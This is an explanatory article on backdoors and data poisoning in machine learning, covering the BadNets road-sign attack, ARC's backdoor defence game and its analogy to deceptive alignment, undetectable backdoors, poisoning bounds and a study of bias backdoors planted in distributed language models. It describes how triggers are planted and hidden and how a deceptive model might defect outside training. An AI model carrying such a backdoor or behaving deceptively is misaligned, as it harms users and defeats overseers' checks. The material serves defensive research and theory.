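# Data poisoning as a special case of backdoor defence

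## Backdoors, triggers and the game between attacker and defender

A backdoor is a change to a machine-learning model that alters its behaviour on inputs carrying a trigger and almost nowhere else. The trigger may be a pattern added to an input, such as a sticker on a photographed object or a password in a text, or it may be one particular input. The model's owner can therefore test it at length on ordinary data and find nothing wrong. Researchers study how an attacker can plant a backdoor, and whether a defender can find it, remove it, or at least notice when an input sets it off.

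In an early demonstration, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (*BadNets*, 2017) trained a neural network to find road signs in photographs taken from a car and classify them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. They copied some of the training photographs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the signs in the copies, and labelled the altered stop signs as speed limits. A network trained on the originals and the copies together averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean pictures, against 90.0% for one trained only on the originals (on speed-limit signs alone, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 82.9%). It labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed limits. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the picture a speed limit with 95% confidence. With handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the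 corner was enough to trigger misclassification, and the error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

Gu and colleagues planted these backdoors by data poisoning, which means altering, adding or replacing training examples so that the trained model serves the attacker. But they had a stronger attacker in mind, an outside company that a user hires to do all the training. Such a company could also change the learning algorithm or set the network's internal numbers by hand. An attacker who can change only the data has less power than one who can supply any model at all. Measuring this difference requires a few ideas from learning theory.

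### Function classes, VC dimension and learnability

The theory treats a trained model as a function that takes an input and returns a label. In the simplest case the label is either 0 or 1, for instance "not a stop sign" or "stop sign". A training set is a list of inputs with their labels. A learning algorithm uses the training set to pick one function from a function class, the set of all functions it could return. For a neural network of fixed design, the class contains every function the network can compute under some setting of its weights.

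The usual measure of how much a class of functions can fit is its VC dimension, written d and named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs, some function in the class gives that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

Suppose that the inputs are numbers on a line and that each function in the class returns 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it. This class shatters the pair 3 and 7 because it can label them in all four ways. The interval from 2 to 4 labels them 1 and 0, the interval from 6 to 8 labels them 0 and 1, the interval from 2 to 8 labels both 1, and an interval containing neither labels both 0. The class can't shatter 3, 5 and 7, because any interval that contains 3 and 7 also contains 5. The same problem arises for any three numbers, so intervals have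 d = 2. Straight lines that divide a plane into a 0 side and a 1 side have d = 3. Shattering d inputs takes at least 2^d different functions, so if every function in a class can be written in R bits, the dimension of the class is at most R.

The standard account of when learning succeeds is Leslie Valiant's 1984 model, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Training examples are drawn at random from a distribution that the learner does not know. The learner must return a function whose chance of mislabelling a fresh input from the same distribution is below a chosen tolerance ("approximately correct"). It has to succeed only with high probability ("probably"), because an unlucky batch of examples can mislead any learner. The guarantee must hold for every distribution. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved that, with two labels, a class is PAC learnable if and only if its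 VC dimension d is finite. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this theorem as one of the central results of classical learning theory.

Valiant's original model assumed that some function in the class labels all the clean data perfectly, which is called the realizable setting. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) recounts how Haussler, and later Kearns, Schapire and Sellie, dropped this assumption. In their agnostic setting, the data may fit no function in the class, and the learner only has to come close to the best function available. A class is still learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite, but learning takes more examples. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) collects bounds for a learner that picks the function with the fewest mistakes on its training set. The number of examples this learner needs grows roughly as d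 divided by the tolerance in the realizable setting, and as d divided by the square of the tolerance in the agnostic one. For a tolerance of 1%, that is on the order of 100d examples against 10,000d, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### ARC's game

Earlier theoretical work on backdoors mostly started from a particular training set, and so concentrated on data poisoning. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) removed the training set in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). The paper defines backdoor defence as a game over a function class that both players know. Here f is the original function, g is the backdoored function and t is the trigger.

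1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method in advance, picks a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A random draw from that distribution fixes the trigger t.
3. The attacker looks at t and picks a backdoored function g from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, so that g(t) ≠ f(t), and it may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from the distribution.
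4. A coin toss settles what the defender receives: either f together with a fresh random input, or g together with t. The defender must work out which pair it is.

ε is the disagreement bound. A small ε constrains the attacker, because g must then be almost a copy of f. If the attacker cannot find a function that meets both conditions in step 3, the defender wins whenever the coin flip selects the backdoored case.

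The defender gets a complete description of one function and can run it on as many random inputs as it likes, but never sees the other function. If it has g, the labels it collects are g's, and a few of them may be wrong. A defender that guesses at random wins half the time. ARC calls a class ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ when some defence wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

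Both functions come from the class, so the game is in the realizable setting. The game has no training set. The attacker may use any procedure to find g, including exhaustive search, and is limited only by the bound on disagreement and the random trigger.

### Why the trigger is random, and why it comes second

The defender has a chance only because the trigger is drawn at random. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that an attacker who could pick the trigger would look for two functions that agree on most inputs, then choose any input on which they disagree. The defender could not tell which function was the original, because the attacker could just as well have swapped the two. The random draw breaks this symmetry, and the attacker now needs a way of planting backdoors that works for almost any input.

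The draw has to come after the choice of f and before the choice of g. If it came after the choice of g, the attacker would not know where to put the backdoor. The reason it has to come after the choice of f is less obvious, and Christiano and colleagues explain it with an example in which the attacker removes a backdoor instead of inserting one.

Suppose the inputs are strings of 20 bits, of which there are about a million, all equally likely. Each function in the class returns 1 on a single string and 0 on all the others. This class is very simple, with a VC dimension of 1. Suppose also that, contrary to the rules, the attacker sees t before choosing f. It chooses f to be the function that returns 1 only on t, and g to be a function that returns 1 only on some other random string. The two functions differ on just two of the roughly million strings, including t, so the attacker has met the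 conditions.

The attacker produces g by removing an oddity that was already in f. Depending on a coin toss, the defender receives either f and a random input or g and t. In both cases, it sees a function with its 1 in a random place and an unrelated random string. Once the attacker has made a small adjustment for the rare case in which the two strings coincide, the two situations have exactly the same distribution, so no defender, however powerful, can do better than guess at random.

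The same class is easy to defend when the game is played in the proper order. The attacker first commits to f, which returns 1 only on some string s. Then t is drawn at random, and it is almost certainly not s, so f(t) = 0. The attacker needs g(t) = 1, and the only such function in the class is the one that returns 1 on t and nowhere else. The defender can therefore flag any input on which the function returns 1, and this would wrongly flag an ordinary input only about once in a million times.

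In the game, the trigger is random, but real attackers can choose theirs. Gu and colleagues, for example, chose a yellow square, which hardly any ordinary photograph of a stop sign contains. ARC presents the random trigger as a simple stand-in for whatever asymmetry between original and backdoored models exists in practice, and suggests other constraints that could replace it, such as a limit on the attacker's computing budget.

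### Why the defender has an input to look at

ARC's defender does runtime detection, which means deciding whether one given input activates a backdoor. This is easier than deciding once, before anyone uses the model, whether it passes inspection. The input can only help, since a defender who could recognise g by inspection alone could ignore the input.

ARC set the game up in this way because inspection alone can be hopeless. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor so that a tiny change to an application, for example in the last digits of the amount requested, secures approval, and it sells this service to applicants. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the company can do this to any model so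 that no efficient tester who only runs the model will find an input on which it differs from the honest version. For certain training methods, even an efficient tester who has the full description of the model and the training data cannot tell it from a clean one.

These results do not rule out defences that run when the model is used. Goldwasser and colleagues describe one in which the user adds random noise to each input before running the model. This requires knowing roughly how large a change the attacker makes to an input. ARC's game does not require that knowledge, and Christiano and colleagues argue that runtime detection is enough whenever the attacker can modify the model only once, because checking inputs afterwards amounts to letting the defender modify the model last.

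### What ARC proved

ARC's first theorem concerns a defender with unlimited computing power. The best confidence this defender can reach is 1 minus a quantity proportional to d × ε, and never less than one half, which it can get by guessing. Its confidence of winning therefore tends to 1 exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d.

The full proof shows that some defence always wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and that some attacker can always limit the defender's winning probability to the larger of 1 − (d − 1)ε/2 and one half. For a class with d = 1,000 and a disagreement bound ε of one in a million, the defender's best winning rate is between 98.5% and 99.95%. If the bound is one in a thousand, which is 1/d, the attacker can reduce that rate to about 50.05%.

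A shattered set shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose the attacker spreads the distribution evenly over d inputs that the class shatters, and picks f at random from a set containing one function for each labelling. Whatever the trigger, the class contains a function that differs from f on that input and agrees with it on the other d − 1, so the two disagree on a fraction 1/d of inputs. Because every labelling was equally likely, the defender has no evidence about which function is the original. When ε is well below 1/d, the attacker lacks this freedom and has to choose a function that is unusual for the class. The defender can then estimate what a more typical function would have returned on the suspect input. ARC's method does this by training several models and taking a vote among them.

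The practical meaning of this result is harder to judge for large neural networks. ARC notes that a network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. With a billion parameters, the formula gives the 98.5% guarantee only when the two functions disagree on no more than one input in a trillion. ARC also acknowledges that bounds of this type are notoriously weak for neural networks. Networks often learn from far fewer examples than the theory requires, and a defence that works by learning should benefit equally.

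The method behind the first theorem takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also study defenders whose running time is polynomial in the input length. They call a class efficiently defendable if such a defender can reach any desired confidence once ε is below some polynomially small threshold. Every class that a polynomial-time algorithm can PAC learn is efficiently defendable.

A class of functions can be defendable without being efficiently learnable. ARC's counterexample is a class of random-looking functions in which any two differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a g close enough to f. Defence is then trivial, but no efficient algorithm can learn the class. Decision trees, which reach a label through a chain of yes-or-no questions about the input, are a more natural case in which defence is quicker than learning. When all inputs are equally likely,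 the defender only has to check the length of the chain for the given input and reject the input if the chain is unusually long, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

ARC proved that a richer class, Boolean circuits of polynomial size, is not efficiently defendable under two cryptographic assumptions. These circuits are networks of simple logic gates and are essentially as expressive as neural networks. The first assumption is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. The second is that programs can be efficiently scrambled so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. Even though the attacker in this theorem changes f only on the trigger, no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than random guessing.

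The circuits theorem is consistent with the first one. A circuit of polynomial size has a description of polynomial length, so the VC dimension of the class is also polynomial, while a disagreement on one input out of 2^n is exponentially small. A defender with unlimited time would therefore win easily. The function itself contains all the information that a defence would need, but an efficient defender cannot do the required computation in the time available.

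ARC built the game as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves cooperatively when it detects signs of training and uncooperatively when it doesn't. In the analogy, f is the cooperative model, g is the deceptive one, and the trigger is an input on which the deceptive model defects. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy is flawed because when a deceptive model defects would depend on how training had shaped it, rather than on a random draw.

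In one of the variants of the game that ARC proposed for further study, a learner has to obtain the original function from a dataset. If the attacker can alter a fixed fraction of that dataset, the game becomes the standard data poisoning setting.

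## What changes when the attacker can only alter training data

ARC made its remark about data poisoning in a list of possible variants and gave no formal reduction between the two settings. But the definitions are similar enough that comparing them move by move shows how far the remark holds.

### Matching the moves

The nearest formal counterpart to ARC's game is the model of instance-targeted poisoning analysed in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022). The attacker knows the test input on which the learner is to fail, but the learner does not. The n labelled training examples and the test input are random draws from a single distribution. The attacker, who also knows the learning algorithm, sees all of these and replaces up to ηn of the training examples with anything it likes, where the fraction η is the poisoning budget. The learner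 then trains on the altered set and labels the test input. One motivating example is a loan applicant who tampers with a bank's training data so that the bank's model will approve his application.

To fit this into ARC's game, let f be the model that the learner would have trained on the clean data, g the model that it trains on the altered data, and t the test input. ARC's requirement that g(t) ≠ f(t) then means that the tampering changed the prediction on t.

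| | ARC's game | Instance-targeted poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original function f | The attacker picks it from the class | The learner's procedure produces it from n clean examples; in the worst case the attacker picks the distribution they come from |
| Trigger t | A random input, drawn after the choice of f | A random test input, known to the attacker but not to the learner during training |
| Backdoored function g | The attacker picks it from the class | The same procedure produces it from the altered examples |
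| What the budget limits | ε, the share of ordinary inputs on which f and g differ | η, the share of training examples that the attacker alters |
| Training procedure | None | The defender picks it, and the attacker knows which one |
| What the defender sees | One function, one input, and as many fresh inputs as it wants, labelled by that function | The altered dataset, and later the test input |
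| How the defender wins | It tells (f, random input) from (g, t) | Its trained model labels t correctly |

The order of events is the same in both columns. The target is random and does not influence f, and the attacker sees it before acting. ARC needed this order to break the symmetry between the two functions.

The last row of the table omits a small mismatch. In ARC's game f is the reference, so the defender only has to notice that g differs from it, whereas the poisoning learner has to match the true label. Hanneke and colleagues split adversarial risk, which is the chance that the attacker can force a mistake on a random test input, into two parts. The first is the learner's ordinary error on clean data, and the second is the chance that some permitted alteration changes the prediction, whether or not the prediction was originally right. The second part doesn't measure accuracy, since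 it is zero for a learner that always answers 0. The adversarial risk is at least the larger of the two parts and at most their sum. If a learner errs on 1% of inputs without any attack, and the attacker can change its prediction on 2%, then the attacker can force a mistake on between 2% and 3%. For an accurate learner, it therefore makes little difference which function is used as f.

ARC's proof also links the two tasks. The models that vote in the detector of Christiano and colleagues learn from labels that the suspect function supplies. If that function is g, up to a fraction ε of the labels are wrong. The detector is then in effect learning from a poisoned dataset, so it needs a learner that withstands poisoning. The general game grew out of the data poisoning case. ARC took the method from the 2022 paper, and says that it could not quote the theorem directly because it was "specialized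 to a data poisoning setup".

ARC's attacker is general in the sense that it can supply any function in the class, but ARC's defender has some advantages over the poisoning learner. The defender can draw a fresh sample for every model it trains, and the attacker must commit to g before seeing any of those samples. The poisoning learner has one dataset, which the attacker has already seen, and must split it to train several independent models.

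### What the attacker gives up

Unlike ARC's attacker, a poisoning attacker gets only the functions that someone else's training procedure will return on a dataset that is mostly clean.

When the attacker can only alter training data, whether they can install a backdoor depends on how the defender trains, even if the backdoored function is in the class. One example is the class of functions that return 1 on a single 20-bit string and 0 on the other million or so. In ARC's game, an attacker who wants a backdoor at t simply picks the function that returns 1 on t. In the poisoning case, if the learner has 1,000 random strings with their labels, the one string that should be labelled 1 is almost certainly not among them, so every label is 0. The attacker replaces one example (η = 0.1%) with t, labelled 1. A learner that has to fit all its data must now return the function the attacker wanted.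 But a learner that splits the data into ten blocks, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote will still almost certainly label t as 0, because the false example can corrupt only one vote.

This restriction matters most for the negative result about Boolean circuits. ARC's attacker wins there by handing over a scrambled program with the trigger built in, which an attacker who can only submit examples cannot do. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) makes the restriction precise for one kind of poisoning, in which the attacker's secret rule for what counts as a trigger can influence training only through the labels of the examples. Any procedure that installs such a rule is also an algorithm for learning it from labelled examples, so if no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, nobody can install it efficiently this way.

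Kaneko's definition of poisoning is narrower than the one in the table. It requires the training inputs to come from the distribution on which the backdoor is later tested, and it excludes attackers who craft inputs to carry information about a secret key. Hanneke and colleagues allow the attacker to insert any input with any label.

### Why η does not determine ε

The budgets ε and η are easy to confuse because both are small fractions. ε limits how often two finished functions may differ on ordinary inputs, while η limits the fraction of training examples the attacker may alter. In ARC's game, the attacker loses the round if it exceeds ε. The poisoning model has no such rule, so the attacker may ruin the trained model completely as long as it alters no more than ηn examples.

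How much damage a given η does depends on the learner. Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true function returns 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards. One reasonable learner puts its cut-off at the smallest training input labelled 1. With many clean examples, the cut-off lands very close to 0.5. But if the attacker replaces one example in a million with the input 0, labelled 1, the learner puts its cut-off at 0 and returns 1 everywhere. The trained model is then wrong on half of all inputs, even though η is one in a million.

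An attacker can shift the cut-off much less if the learner picks the one with the fewest mistakes on its training set. The true cut-off makes at most ηn mistakes on the altered data, so the chosen one also makes at most ηn. Restoring the original examples adds at most ηn more. The chosen cut-off is therefore wrong on at most a share 2η of the clean examples, and on roughly the same share of fresh inputs if the dataset is large. For this learner η limits ε, but the limit comes from the defender's choice of algorithm.

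The attacker's η can also be much larger than ε. In the example with the 20-bit strings, the attacker altered one training example in a thousand, but the resulting function differs from the original on only about two inputs in a million. If clean data never contain the trigger, an attacker can make η large by putting the trigger in many training examples while ε stays at zero.

Even a small ε does not protect every input. A model that errs on a share 2η of inputs looks harmless on average, but an attacker who knows the target input can try to make the model err on it, and can produce a different poisoned model for each target. Hanneke and colleagues proved that in the realizable setting the share of targets on which the best learner can still fail grows as d × η, where d is the VC dimension of the class, so the same η puts far more targets at risk for a rich class than for a simple one.

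### What the defender gains and loses

The poisoning defender receives the dataset before any model exists, so it can choose the learning algorithm, throw away suspicious examples, or train many models and compare them. ARC's defender receives a finished function and cannot influence how it was produced.

The poisoning defender, however, can no longer trust its inputs. ARC's defender samples inputs from the ordinary distribution, and only their labels may be wrong. In a poisoned dataset, the attacker may have invented both the input and the label, and may have removed the genuine examples that would have contradicted them. The defender may know that at least 99% of the examples are clean but be unable to be sure of any particular one.

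A defender in this position could try to do four different things, and results about one often don't carry over to the others.

The defender can filter the data by finding the altered examples and discarding them before training. If this worked, no other defence would be needed, but the defender has to recognise the altered examples from the dataset alone.

The defender can train robustly, leaving the altered examples in the dataset and picking an algorithm whose predictions a limited number of them cannot change. Hanneke and colleagues' theorem is about this task. The learner in the theorem does not identify which examples were altered, or detect whether any were.

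A defender can inspect the trained model for a backdoor. Kaneko points out that this covers several different problems. The defender might want to know whether a backdoor is present, produce one input that sets it off, work out the full rule for what counts as a trigger, or remove the behaviour without learning the rule. His own results concern only recovering the rule. The bank example of Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls training can make even detecting a backdoor infeasible.

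Finally, the defender can check at runtime whether an input triggers the backdoor, as the defender in ARC's game does. A defender who can train robustly can also do this with little extra work, by comparing the suspect model's answer with the robust model's answer on the same input. But a runtime detector isn't enough to produce a robust model, because it leaves the suspect model unchanged and, when there are more than two possible labels, can flag an input without identifying the right label.

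Which of these tasks are possible depends on when the defender gets involved. A company that trains its own model on data from elsewhere can attempt all four, while someone who downloads a finished model can usually attempt only the last two.

### Where the fraction comes from

In 1985, a year after he introduced PAC learning, Valiant introduced the idea of an adversary who corrupts a limited share of the training data. In his model, now called malicious noise, each example has a fixed, independent probability of being erroneous, and the adversary can choose what the erroneous examples look like. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the target function, the distribution and the current state of the learning algorithm.

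Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), worked out how much malicious error a learner can tolerate in its training data. Their examples of error sources are unreliable communication equipment and a teacher who is occasionally wrong, and sabotage was not their main concern. They assumed the worst about the errors because they saw no good reason to assume anything milder. They also noted that their results would still hold against a stronger adversary that arbitrarily modifies a fixed fraction of the whole sample, and suggested that this describes equipment that fails in bursts.

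*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) defines a separate model for this kind of adversary. The adversary first sees the complete sample, then chooses a fraction of the examples and replaces each with an arbitrary one. It may use everything it knows about the target function, the distribution and the algorithm. An insider who can edit a stored dataset is in roughly this position. A malicious adversary, who gets control of examples at random, is more like someone whose contributions reach the training set only by chance.

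The effect of letting the adversary select the examples can be calculated. Suppose that only two inputs, A and B, occur, and that two functions in the class agree on A and disagree on B. The adversary wants each label to appear equally often on examples of B, so that the learner cannot tell which function is the true one.

- A nasty adversary relabels half of the examples of B. It can afford this as long as B makes up no more than 2η of the data.
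- A malicious adversary cannot remove the genuine examples of B that chance has left alone, so it has to outweigh them. If B has probability p, genuine examples of B make up (1 − η)p of the sample, and the adversary can add at most η with the false label. The two balance when p = η/(1 − η).

In both cases, a learner that returns a fixed label for B will mislabel it for one of the two functions. With η = 10%, that means an error of 20% against the nasty adversary and about 11% against the malicious one. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites 2η and η/(1 − η) as the lowest errors that learners with fixed answers can achieve, for every class that meets some mild conditions. Learners that may randomise their answers can do better. *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021) gives the second limit as the highest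 noise rate a learner can tolerate for a given error. A learner can reach an error of 1% only if the malicious noise rate is at most 0.01/1.01, or just under 1%.

For learners with unlimited computing power, the factor of about two is harmless. The new results of Blanc and colleagues concern learners that must run in polynomial time. If such a learner has to cope with every possible distribution of inputs, malicious and nasty noise are essentially equivalent. If the distribution is fixed and known, nasty noise can be much harder to handle. Assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert), there are classes that an efficient learner can learn accurately despite malicious noise at some rate η, but that no efficient learner can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at a thousandth of that rate. The same is true for any other factor in place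 of a thousand. The gap shrinks to a factor of two for learners whose output does not change when someone adds the same input to the data twice, once with each label. Many natural algorithms have this property, but the separation is still a reason for caution about applying guarantees for random corruption to an attacker who chooses which examples to corrupt.

The adversaries in all of these models want to raise the learner's average error. The interest in particular targets came from computer security. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classifies the ways of attacking a learning system, using network intrusion detection as its example. "Causative" attacks work through the training data, while "exploratory" attacks only probe the finished system. Either kind can be indiscriminate or aimed at one particular point, and its goal can be either to let an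 intrusion through or to cause so many errors that the operators switch the system off. Instance-targeted poisoning is the causative attack aimed at one point.

Barreno and colleagues also suggested defences, in a section they called speculative. The operator could penalise complicated models, add some randomness to the position of the decision boundary, or ignore data that may be tainted. They also proposed testing the trained system on a set of known intrusions and close variants of them, where an unusual number of misses would suggest tampering. This test needs examples that the operator can trust, which the operator is not given in the poisoning model.

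Unlike instance-targeted poisoning, a backdoor like the one Gu and colleagues planted in their road-sign classifier also requires the attacker to change the input at test time, in their case by sticking a yellow square on the sign. In the table above, the attacker does not change the test input, and the target t is an ordinary input. Guarantees for inputs drawn from the clean distribution do not automatically extend to an input with a yellow square on it.

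### When the model builder is the attacker

All of this assumes that the attacker is an outsider and that an honest defender does the training. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*. Their attacker builds the model and distributes it through a platform such as Hugging Face, where other people download it. The attacker's goal might be to make the model speak badly of a certain politician or company.

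Das and colleagues observe that earlier work on attacks and defences mostly considered poisoning rates of 5% or less, because an outsider has to avoid alerting whoever trains the model. A malicious builder does not have to hide the data from anyone, so it can poison any share, up to all of it. It can also use poisoned examples that a data curator might notice. For instance, Das and colleagues tried appending the biased answer to a normal answer to the same question, hoping to entangle the two so that a defender could not remove one without damaging the other.

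η doesn't limit this attacker, so a guarantee that holds for every η below some threshold offers no protection. The builder still has to produce a model that people want to use. The study assumes that the victim checks the model's score on a standard benchmark of general knowledge, so the builder has to preserve its behaviour on ordinary questions. This requirement is a rough practical counterpart of ε, and it makes the malicious builder much closer to ARC's attacker than to an outside poisoner. A builder who chooses the training data can produce any function that the training procedure can fit, and one who edits the weights by hand isn't limited even to those functions.

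The defender has to work with the finished model, because it no longer has a dataset to filter or a training run to make robust. Das and colleagues tested two defences in more than 1,000 evaluations. One retrains the suspect model so that its internal activations change more smoothly from layer to layer, since triggered inputs tend to cause irregular jumps. The other runs a second model that the defender assumes is clean alongside the suspect model, and replaces words to which the suspect model gives a suspiciously high probability. Both reduced the biased behaviour, but with either a substantial loss in the model's general performance or a lot of extra computation.

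### What the variant does for ARC's analogy

The data poisoning variant improves ARC's analogy with deceptive alignment in one respect. Someone who worries that a model is deceptive can usually examine more than the model itself, because the developer can record the whole training process, including the data. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this information might be enough to detect a trigger even in an obfuscated model. In their circuits theorem, for instance, a defender who had the secret key used to construct the function could easily spot the trigger. The poisoning variant gives the defender at least the dataset, while the original game provides no record of training.

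In another respect, limiting the attacker to training data makes the analogy worse. A poisoning attacker is an outsider who tampers with a fraction η of the data, but ARC is concerned that ordinary training could produce a deceptive model without any outsider. In that case η is zero, and a perfect filter would find nothing to remove. A guarantee that the trained model stays close to what clean data would have produced doesn't help if clean data produce the deceptive model. ARC raises a similar objection to its own defence, which trains new models from scratch and would probably run into the same problem.

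Another variant on ARC's list fits the concern better. It leaves out the dataset and gives the defender the full trace of the attacker's computation, as a stand-in for watching training.

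## Splitting the training set and voting: the best possible guarantee

One false example can cause a learner that must fit all its data to make a wrong prediction, but it usually doesn't change the vote among models trained on separate blocks of the data. Hanneke and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem about every class with a finite VC dimension. They also proved that no learner can improve on the result by more than a constant factor.

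The theorem bounds the adversarial risk, the chance that an attacker who may alter ηn training examples can make the learner mislabel a random test input. The attacker can alter the data differently for each target. An adversarial risk of 2% therefore means that for 2% of inputs, the attacker can alter the training set so that the learner mislabels that input, but a single poisoned model need not err on all of them.

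### Stable Partition and Vote

The algorithm, called Stable Partition and Vote, has three steps.

1. Cut the training set into about 7ηn disjoint blocks, each with at least 1/(7η) examples.
2. Train one model on each block with an ordinary learning algorithm.
3. Label a new input by majority vote.

The learner needs η in advance, because η sets the number of blocks. Each example belongs to only one block, so one altered example can change only one vote. An attacker with ηn alterations can therefore change about a seventh of the votes. To win, the attacker also needs many other models that would be wrong about the target without any tampering.

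Suppose there are a million training examples, the attacker may alter 100 of them (η = 0.0001), the class has VC dimension d = 10, and some function in the class fits the clean data perfectly. The learner splits the examples into 700 blocks of about 1,430. Hanneke and colleagues train each model with an algorithm of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, whose chance of mislabelling a fresh input after m clean examples is at most d/(m + 1). Here that bound is about 0.7%, so on average at most 4.9 of 700 models trained on clean blocks are wrong about a random target.

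The vote can go wrong only if at least 350 models are wrong. The attacker can spoil 100, so at least 250 of the mistakes must come from models trained on untouched blocks. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and averages 4.9 can reach 250 with probability at most 4.9/250, or about 2%. The adversarial risk is therefore at most about 2%.

The published proof uses a coarser count. After rounding, the attacker can spoil at most a sixth of the blocks. If fewer than a sixth of the models would be wrong on the target if trained on clean data, then fewer than a third of the votes are wrong after the attack, and the majority is right. By Markov's inequality, the chance that at least a sixth of the models would be wrong is at most six times the error rate of a single model. That error rate is at most 7dη for blocks of this size, so the adversarial risk is at most 42dη, or 4.2%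 in the example. The bound holds for every distribution that some function in the class fits perfectly, and for every n large enough that the attacker can alter at least one example. The learner is deterministic, so the attacker can predict everything it will do.

This protection greatly reduces accuracy. Without an attacker, the same base algorithm trained on all million examples would err on at most 0.001% of inputs. Collecting more data does not help if η stays the same. With ten million examples, the learner has ten times as many blocks of the same size, but the attacker can also alter ten times as many examples.

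Markov's inequality doesn't assume that the 700 models make their mistakes independently. They all label the same target, and some targets are hard for all of them. For instance, most blocks of 1,430 examples may contain nothing similar to a rare kind of input. The inequality allows for the worst case, in which the mistakes all fall on a few such targets. If the mistakes were independent, 250 simultaneous mistakes would almost never happen, and the bound would be much looser than necessary.

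### How large the blocks should be

Larger blocks produce more accurate models but fewer of them, so each altered example spoils a larger share of the vote. The same calculation gives the following bounds for other numbers of blocks, again with a million examples and 100 alterations.

| Blocks | Examples per block | Error of one clean model, at most | Untouched models that must err | Adversarial risk, at most |
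|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5,000 | 0.2% | 0 | no guarantee |
| 300 | 3,333 | 0.3% | 50 | 1.8% |
| 400 | 2,500 | 0.4% | 100 | 1.6% |
| 700 | 1,429 | 0.7% | 250 | 2.0% |
| 2,000 | 500 | 2.0% | 900 | 4.4% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.9% | 4,900 | 20% |

With 200 blocks, the attacker alone can spoil half the votes. The best bound, 16dη, comes at about 4ηn blocks, though anything from 300 to 700 blocks gives nearly the same bound. Hanneke and colleagues did not try to optimise such constants, and the factor of seven keeps their proof short.

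### Why no learner can do much better

To prove the matching lower bound, Hanneke and colleagues take d inputs that the class shatters. They make one very common, give each of the other d − 1 probability η/2, and choose the correct labels by coin toss.

In the running example, nine rare inputs each appear about 50 times in a million training examples, and the attacker may alter 100 examples. If the target is one of the nine, the attacker can relabel every copy of it as 0, or every copy as 1. The other inputs don't help the learner recover the true label, because the class contains a function for every combination of labels. The attacker always wins if the learner relies on the labels it sees, and a learner that ignores them can only guess, so it is wrong half the time. The nine rare inputs together make up 0.045% of the distribution, so every learner has an adversarial risk of at least half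 that, or about 0.02%.

The general theorem gives a lower bound of dη/32, or 1% if that is smaller. It applies to every class with at least three functions, even if the learner makes random choices that the attacker cannot see. Together with the upper bound, it shows that the best achievable adversarial risk is dη up to a constant factor. The upper bound of 42dη is more than 1,300 times the lower bound, and Hanneke and colleagues list closing this gap as an open problem.

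The proof also indicates that an attacker can overwhelm the evidence about an input only if the data contain few genuine examples relevant to it. A loan applicant with a very unusual profile would therefore have a better chance of corrupting the bank's decision than one who resembles thousands of others.

Another drawback is that the vote usually isn't a member of the original class. For example, a majority vote of 700 straight lines can have a jagged boundary. Such a model is harder to interpret, and running it requires running all 700 models. A learner that always returns a function from the class is called proper. For half-spaces (the generalisation of straight lines to any number of dimensions), Hanneke and colleagues give a proper variant, which returns a single half-space that agrees with the vote wherever the vote is lopsided enough. Its adversarial risk is at most 20d³η. With d =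 10 and η = 0.0001, this bound is 2, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Nobody had established whether the cubic dependence on d is necessary.

### When the attacker's share shrinks

The partition-and-vote idea predates 2022. In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) found that, for every PAC-learnable class, a learner can still push its error below any chosen tolerance by collecting more data if the number of the attacker's alterations grows more slowly than the dataset. For example, an attacker limited to √n alterations can change 0.1% of a million examples but only 0.01% of a hundred million.

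If the attacker cannot foresee the learner's random choices, the learner can simply train on a random subset of the data. With b alterations among n examples, the subset contains √(n/b) examples. For 100 alterations in a million, the learner trains on 100 examples, and the chance that any of them is altered is at most 1%. As b/n shrinks, the subset grows and the chance of including an altered example falls, so the error tends to zero. The method is also proper if the underlying learner is. But it discards most of the data. For d = 10, the error bound for a model trained on 100 clean examples is about 10%, five times the bound for the vote.

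An attacker who knows which 100 examples the learner will pick can alter those. Gao and colleagues used partition and vote against this stronger attacker. If the learner cuts the dataset into blocks by position, an attacker who can reorder the data may change many blocks at once. For example, moving one example to the front shifts the examples after it and can push one across each boundary. Their learner instead assigns each example to a block with a hash function, which computes the block number from the example's content.

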